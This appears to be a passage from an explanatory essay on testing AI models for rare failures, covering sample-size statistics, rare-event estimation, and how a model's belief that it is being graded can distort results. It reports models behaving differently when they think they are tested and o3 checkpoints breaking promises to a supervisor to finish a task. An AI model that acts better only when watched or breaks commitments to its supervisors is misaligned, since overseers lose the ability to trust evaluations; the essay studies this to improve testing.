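A model that completes 300 independent runs without failing could still have a failure rate of nearly 1 in 100. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a general rule that after no events in n cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n. In a million uses, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 10,000 failures.

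Two perfect scores do not show that load is harmless either. If a load raised the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, there would still be a 22 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300 loaded runs. The limit of 3/n also applies only to runs like those in the test, so 300 runs on ten easy items would reveal little about the requests real users send.

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that statisticians have known for decades how many trials it takes to demonstrate very small failure rates. Developers face a particular difficulty because users often send far more queries than any test includes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore gives each query a continuous risk score, even when the model's output shows no failure, and uses the pattern of scores to predict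 failures over a larger number of queries.

Another approach is to regularly shift sampling toward partly written replies that look more likely to end in a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using the model's internal states to identify those replies, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives. Researchers could use either approach with and without load, but they would have to check that the risk scores or internal signals work equally well in both conditions.

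### What if the model thinks it is being graded?

A load can change a model's behaviour without weakening its dispositions if it changes whether the model classifies a prompt as a test. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests that it classifies as tests and 88 percent of the rest. If it classifies 80 percent of these requests as tests when there is no load, it will refuse 96 percent overall. If a long, messy context lowers that share to 20 percent, refusals will fall to 90 percent, even if the load has no other effect.

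Control items, such as adding up months, would not reveal the problem, because a belief about grading may reduce a model's refusals without affecting its control results. That would look exactly like a selective decline. A strange second task could also bias results in the opposite direction, by making a prompt look more like a test and so improving the model's behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues show how large an effect such beliefs can have. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

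The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The difference is 4.2 in log-odds, nearly three times the whole effect of load on conflict items in the invented example. An earlier version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, a difference of about 0.75 in log-odds.

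These versions had received no safety training, so the effect may be smaller in models that people use. The documents also described opposite preferences unusually clearly, whereas a load would probably change a model's beliefs about grading only slightly. Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which reasoning about being tested reduced their covert actions.

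Telling the model that nobody is grading it is unreliable, because a capable model may treat the statement as part of a test, and any added sentence can have effects of its own. In experiments by Nayan and colleagues, models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests in their original form, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. Since both statements had a similar effect, the models may have responded more to the serious tone than to the prospect of a grade. Calling a situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model.

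It is better to measure how much each prompt looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show a model a transcript and ask several questions about whether the transcript comes from a test or from real use. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Across 12 models, a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

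Researchers could score the loaded and unloaded prompts in this way, using separate contexts so that the questions do not affect the main results. They should choose questions that work well for the model being tested, because a set that suits one model can be nearly useless for another. They should also compare transcripts written by the same model, since a model's writing style affects the score. If the loaded prompts look much more or less like tests than the unloaded ones, they need more realistic prompts, perhaps taken from real sessions with the users' permission.

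For a stronger test, developers who can fine-tune the model could train two copies to hold opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as Højmark and colleagues did, and run the whole load test on both. If both copies showed a selective decline of similar size, their beliefs about what graders reward could not easily explain it.
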